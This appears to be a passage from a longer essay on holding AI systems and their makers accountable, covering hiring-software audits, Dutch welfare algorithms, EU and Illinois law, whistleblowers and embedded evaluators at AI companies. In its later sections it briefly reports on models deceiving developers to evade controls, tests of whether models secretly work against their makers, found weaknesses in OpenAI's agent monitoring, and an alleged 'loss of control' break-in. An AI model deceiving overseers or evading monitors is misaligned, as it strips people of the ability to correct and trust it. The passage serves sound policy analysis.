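Company limits on military use of AI models face a serious democratic objection. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a government that fights unlawfully. If a handful of companies make the best models, their terms of use could restrict an army almost as a law would, without a parliamentary vote. A future executive might also use this power for worse ends, such as refusing to help defend an ally because another customer objected.

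Companies can reply that a government has no general right to a private firm's work. Anthropic did not stop the department from buying another model or building its own. If Congress believes the army must have such a product, it can pass a law, which its members will then have to defend in public. A company is also entitled, and arguably obliged, to tell a customer that its product is unsafe for a certain purpose. It isn't dictating how the customer should work, any more than a ladder maker is when it states a weight limit.

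This reply is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. Whether a model can reliably identify a lawful target is partly a technical question, and the model's maker knows more about that than most generals do. But how closely a state may watch its citizens is mainly a question about rights, on which Anthropic has no special knowledge. Like any supplier, it may still refuse to take part on grounds of conscience.

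A government that can buy elsewhere also has less reason to punish the company that refused. Losing one contract is an ordinary business risk, but the "supply chain risk" designation could also discourage other customers and deter other suppliers from setting limits. An engineer who believes a system is unreliable will find it harder to say so if the last company that did was penalised.

Five researchers cited by Varella, including Jessica Dorsey and Elke Schwarz, argue that companies cannot be the final arbiters when a government makes unreasonable demands. That seems right, and Google's reversal supports it. Company limits help while there is no adequate law, but they are a poor substitute for one. They would be more useful if companies published them, wrote them into contracts and gave notice before relaxing them, so that employees and legislators had time to object.

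### What researchers add and who pays them

University researchers developed most of the concepts that make these arguments precise, such as tracking and tracing. Diplomats can use them to ask what a rival text would permit. But researchers can also produce more definitions than negotiators have time to consider.

Researchers also develop design methods. In the 1990s Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop value sensitive design, in which engineers identify the people a product affects, find out what those people care about, and change the product accordingly. Those people include indirect stakeholders, who never use the product. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in Tempe, was one. A team using the method would have had to list pedestrians, and might have asked how people actually cross that road, including away from the crossings. The method provides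 no way to settle conflicts between what pedestrians and passengers want, and it does not give designers the authority to delay a launch.

Testing is probably the most valuable contribution, because it can show that a rule doesn't work. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers undermined the hope that human overseers would correct discriminatory programs. A company selling recruitment software would have had little reason to pay for that experiment or publish the result.

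Funding can influence which questions researchers ask and how they describe the answers. The best evidence comes from medicine. A 2017 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical research, found that studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Research on AI may not show the same effect, but there is no good reason to assume that it doesn't. In a 2021 paper, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The comparison is harsh, since tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on a danger they knew about, but the incentives are similar.

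Armies and campaign groups that fund research have interests, as companies do. The US Army paid for some of Ronald Arkin's early work on robots that would obey the laws of war. He has been open about the funding, and it doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence before relying on his argument. The same applies to research that campaign groups commission, because the researchers may be less likely to look for autonomous weapons that reduce civilian deaths.

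Depending on a company for access can compromise researchers as much as taking its money. Only the developer can let them examine a model's internal records, and a researcher who embarrasses one company may be denied access by another. Disclosing funding helps readers, but it doesn't address the studies that nobody carried out. Public money for replication and a legal right of access for qualified researchers would deal with more of the problem. Until those exist, contracts should at least let researchers publish without the company's approval, apart from a short check for private data and security risks.

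### When participation changes something

A sceptic could conclude that participation is mostly for show. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made this charge in 1969 in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She reproduced a French student poster that conjugated "to participate" and ended with "they profit". She placed consultation in the middle of her ladder, among the forms of "tokenism", because officials can ignore what they hear.

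The charge that consultation is only for show is often fair. A company may announce an ethics panel after it has finished the product, and a ministry may invite comments on a decision it has already made. Such exercises can do harm, because they let the organisation claim public support and take up time that participants could have spent opposing the project.

Arnstein's remedy was to give citizens more power, with citizen control at the top of her ladder. This is too simple for many technical decisions. For example, a jury of thirty-six citizens should not set the voltage of a pacemaker. A group can also have influence without control, as the observers in Geneva may have had when words they wanted appeared in the July draft. We therefore need a way to recognise a group's influence even when it has no veto.

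An organisation should ask for people's views before it signs the contract, because afterwards they can influence only the details at most. Participants also need the relevant documents, and enough money to take part without losing wages. The organisation should reply to each main objection in writing and say what it changed, or why it changed nothing. "Don't do this" must be one of the possible answers, because if participants can only suggest improvements, the organisation has already decided the main question.

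The two juries had a fair amount of time and information but no power over any actual system. The observers in Geneva were involved early and knew the subject thoroughly, but a single state could dispute their right to speak. A consumer group in the standards committee may have the drafts and some funding, though it cannot vote.

The welfare office could do better than any of these at modest cost. Before it buys the fraud program, it could pay twelve people, most of them current or former claimants, to meet for six days with an adviser they chose. They would see the supplier's test results and the proposed pass mark. If two thirds objected, the director would have to postpone the purchase for three months and publish an answer. She could still go ahead then, because she, unlike the panel, is accountable to elected councillors. The panel would meet again after a year with the power to ask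 for the appeal figures.

Some panels would be wrong. A director could still choose friendly members, but drawing members by lot from the list of claimants would prevent this. A director could also still write evasive answers, which are harder to prevent, but they would be on record when the first family appealed.

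## How outsiders check who answers for outcomes

The panel of claimants can ask the welfare office for its appeal figures, but it has no way to find out whether they are accurate. A check that could do so needs five things:

1. a standard that defines failure
2. access to the evidence that would reveal a failure
3. independence from the organisation under examination
4. competence to understand the evidence
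5. a consequence for missing the standard

An outside check needs an independent expert, full access to the files, a set pass rate and consequences for missing it. If any one of these is missing, the others can be worthless. Suppose an expert with no ties to the office reads every file and finds that caseworkers correctly judged 40 of the 60 test cases involving innocent people. If nobody has set a pass rate, the director can call this a success. If the pass rate is 54 of the 60 but nothing happens when staff miss it, she can leave everything as it is.

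### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must notify applicants about the software. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that they must also publish a summary of the audit on their website, with the data sources and an "impact ratio" for each group. If a program recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75.

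In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues studied whether employers were complying with the law. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5% of the sample, and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low number, 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

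The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such software. The law also covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Under the city's rules, software qualifies only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters weigh the score alongside everything else, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Adding a recruiter can also exempt the software, even if the recruiter never disagrees with its output. The SCHUFA ruling made a similar loophole harder to use in Europe.

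In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. His staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. He also said in his announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Applicants who never receive the required notice are unlikely to complain, because the notice is how they would have learned about the software. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations,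 according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The standard would be weak even if it were better enforced. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the program, unless a discrimination law forbids it. For programs that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

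*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also doesn't specify whether an auditor should examine the software alone or the whole decision, including the recruiter. An audit of the software alone cannot show whether recruiters correct its mistakes. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors examine an organisation's governance and its assessment of risks as well as the ratios. Such an audit would come closer to testing human control, but the law does not require it.

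### Illinois, California and the White House

Three American measures from 2026 concern audits of AI developers or the auditors themselves. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that on 6 July Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large developers. In September, California created a register of AI auditors, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. The table compares these measures with New York City's law.

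| | New York City | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers using covered hiring software | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody, but auditors must register before selling covered audits | Six companies that volunteered |
| Start | July 2023 | January 2028 | January 2029 | September 2026 |
| Standard | Bias ratios without a pass mark | The Act's duties and the developer's own safety framework | Rules on the auditor's conduct | No common test |
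| Who pays | The employer or the software's supplier | The developer | The parties decide, and auditors pay the state a fee | Each company decides |
| Who sees the results | The public sees a summary | The public and the state see a summary and a redacted report | The organisation that the auditor examines | A committee of the company's board |
| Consequence | Fines from $500 | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The state can strike off an auditor | None in law |

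The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Its definition includes harm from a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Act gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer may require auditors to read the material on the premises and forbid them to take notes, which protects secrets but will also make it harder to check a long report for mistakes.

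The auditor must have demonstrated competence, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient.

The developer also sets much of the standard. Each company writes a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company follows it. A company with a cautious framework could therefore fail its audit while a company with a lax one passes. This is better than nothing, because each company has to publish its framework and justify any significant change within 30 days, so critics can compare companies. The fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of annual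 revenue even for the smallest developer covered by the Act.

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not take a job with an organisation while auditing it, or audit one when another interest would impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from joining an organisation within 12 months of auditing it. Without that rule, an auditor could give a company a favourable report and take a job there days later.

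The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register was "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, Citizen Portal reports. A supporter of the bill compared AI audits with audited financial statements. The Chamber is right that accountants have far more settled rules, but financial auditing also shows why rules for auditors matter. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until its collapse in 2001, and in 2000 it earned more from consulting for Enron than from the audit. Congress then created a public body to inspect auditors of listed companies. According to CIO Dive, a second Californian law, SB 813, sets out how organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, so standards may develop alongside the register.

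The White House accord calls for companies to have four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. It is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If an auditor found that a company's controls did not work, the accord would let the board hear about it but would give no one outside the company the power to act.

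### How Dutch campaigners stopped SyRI

Courts can apply a binding standard and enforce it, which voluntary auditors cannot do. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data on matters such as work, debts, housing and benefits to find people who might be committing fraud. It flagged some of them as worth investigating, without telling them. The government used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

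In March 2018 several civil society groups sued the state. They included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, privacy organisations and a body that represents benefit claimants. The trade union federation FNV joined later, and Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote to the court in their support.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in detecting fraud. But the state had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that disclosure would let people adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not verify how SyRI worked, or whether the government had done enough to prevent discrimination against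 poorer people and migrants.

The claimants never had access to the model, which would normally have ruined a technical audit. This helped them in court, because the state had to justify its interference with people's privacy and could not do so while keeping the method secret. Outsiders could use the same approach elsewhere. For example, a law could presume a benefits program unlawful until the agency lets an independent expert test it.

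The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, but the lawsuit could not settle how much data the state should combine in future. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law, which opponents call "Super SyRI". It lets public bodies, and in some cases companies, share data to detect fraud and organised crime.

### The childcare-benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which involved a different agency and program, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It then demanded that they repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

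The authority used a risk model, which learned from past cases, to choose which applications staff should check. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official who reviewed a selected application received no information about why the model had given it a high score, so the official was in much the same position as the person with the light bulb.

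Officials, not the model, chose to make parents repay a whole year's benefit for a small mistake, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that policy for years. Better software would have spared some parents an investigation, but it would not have made the repayment demands fairer.

Affected families and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the tax authority for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the tax authority had treated more than 200 families unfairly after stopping their benefits, and recommended compensation. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then obtained documents showing that the problem was much wider, while a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. That December a parliamentary committee published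 *Unprecedented Injustice*, which reported that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

The families had seen the evidence of unfairness long before anyone with the power to stop it took them seriously. Each family received at least €30,000 once the state recognised them as victims, although many waited years for a decision. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, and the government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022. A register helps people ask about a program before it harms them, but only if its entries are complete.

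### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

A right to complain is supposed to shorten that delay. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. A charity could therefore complain on behalf of claimants who are afraid to give their names. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right to a particular decision. Data protection law is stronger, since the regulator must investigate a complaint and report the outcome, and can be taken to court if it doesn't.

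Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they think harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A single mother whose benefits have stopped could learn that a fraud score prompted the investigation and that the caseworker relied on a missing payslip, which she could then send. The explanation would not show her whether the system flags too many single mothers, because checking that requires other people's records.

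To investigate such patterns, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can use Article 77 to obtain documentation that the Act requires, if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to show whether a breach has occurred, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. An equality body could request a test in which the fraud program scores two sets of invented claims that differ only in whether the claimant is a single parent.

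These articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but their effect is limited for now because the rules for high-risk systems, including the duties to keep most of the relevant documents, do not apply to listed uses until 2 December 2027. Until then, an equality body may have a right to documents that no one was required to write, and a company can argue that its program does not yet count as high-risk under Article 86. People can already use data protection law to demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, as the Court of Justice held in a 2025 case about a credit check in Austria.

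### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Public databases collect reports of harms that might otherwise look like isolated accidents. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, and editors decide which to publish. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically searches news articles for incidents. A council can look up failures of similar programs before it buys fraud-detection software. But both databases depend heavily on the press, so they are more likely to include a self-driving car's crash than a family's wrongly suspended benefits. They also can't show how often a system fails, because people don't report when it works.

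Mandatory reports can fill some of these gaps. Under the Illinois Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. It must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Three of its four categories require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was physically hurt, might not qualify. The Act does not require the developer to warn the victim, and the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. The public will see only anonymised totals, starting in 2029.

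Employees often know about a problem before it causes a reportable incident. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report certain breaches of EU law at work, and since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason. The European Commission has run a confidential channel for reports to its AI Office since November 2025.

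Illinois's whistleblower protections take effect in January 2027. They cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who reasonably believe that their company poses a specific danger from a catastrophic risk or has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on what the company has done. The protections apply to reports made to the state, a federal authority or someone with the right role inside the company, but not to reports made to outside evaluators.

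A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 suggests that this omission may matter. The company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an engineer who is unsure whether she could lose her job for talking to an evaluator will probably say less. A company that invites evaluators could avoid this by giving its staff written permission to answer their questions.

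### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Outside testers usually see only the finished model, but embedded evaluators can also look at how it behaved in training and ask the engineers about it.

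The companies then had to agree on terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that in early October both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei, however, had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

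Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but a damaging report would put its joint business with Anthropic at risk as well as its evaluation fee.

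A month after the pledge, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. METR cannot access customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

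OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

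These arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for several reasons. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but notes that Transluce's lasts only six weeks and that Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

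Zvi also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so they may not explain why staff let the test continue before the Hugging Face break-in.

The programmes had produced limited public evidence by late November, and most of METR's published work came from narrower reviews. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses (METR, 2026). The review shows that outsiders can find problems the company missed, but not yet whether either company would delay a product because of them.

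### Secrecy, capture and cost

Companies reasonably fear that evaluators will leak their secrets. Some evaluators work with several competitors, and a stolen model could be dangerous as well as valuable. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic restricts redactions to a few categories fixed in advance and withholds the embedded team's work from METR's other researchers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on nonpublic evidence. With these safeguards, readers can tell that something is missing but not whether it was important. A regulator with access to the full report could settle disputes over redactions, which would be better than asking the public to trust either side.

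Capture is harder to prevent, because an evaluator who depends on a company can soften a report without lying. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Non-profit evaluators can use their own funds, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors can change their minds, and companies would still decide which evaluators to admit.

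A public body could choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act, so it could extend the charge to cover audits. Developers would still pay for the audits, but auditors would no longer have to please them as customers. The state would then need to avoid favouring friendly audit firms, for instance by assigning qualified auditors at random.

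Cost also limits how much evaluators can examine. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He is right if the aim is to check everything, but a small team can still investigate a few important claims thoroughly if it chooses them and states what it left out. A larger team may also be affordable. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, twenty auditors at a hypothetical $400,000 a year each would cost $8 million, or 1.6% of revenue.

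### Why the state still has to enforce

Civil society groups can find failures that officials overlook, but they usually can't compel anyone to hand over evidence or stop using a system. The students in New York could count missing audits, but they couldn't make employers disclose whether they used hiring software. The campaigners against SyRI could name the law they thought the state had broken, but they still needed a court to disapply the legislation behind the system. Charities also choose cases according to their money and interests, so people with an unpopular problem may find no group to take it up.

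Public enforcement can fail too. New York City's department missed most of the possible breaches that the Comptroller found, and in the childcare scandal the state itself caused the harm. Such failures are particularly hard to remedy in Illinois, because only the Attorney General can seek fines for a missing audit or an unreported incident, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. Outsiders therefore need ways to check regulators as well as companies. They could have a right to be told why a regulator declined to investigate, and a court or ombudsman could review those reasons.

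In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state must prove these allegations, but a court can order OpenAI to produce documents and its managers to testify under oath, including about decisions that the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

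Campaigners and prosecutors can also monitor the same agreement. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. The most important, according to the civil society campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The campaign can compare the directors' public conduct with this requirement and publish what it finds. It can't read the minutes of their meetings, but the attorneys general can demand them.
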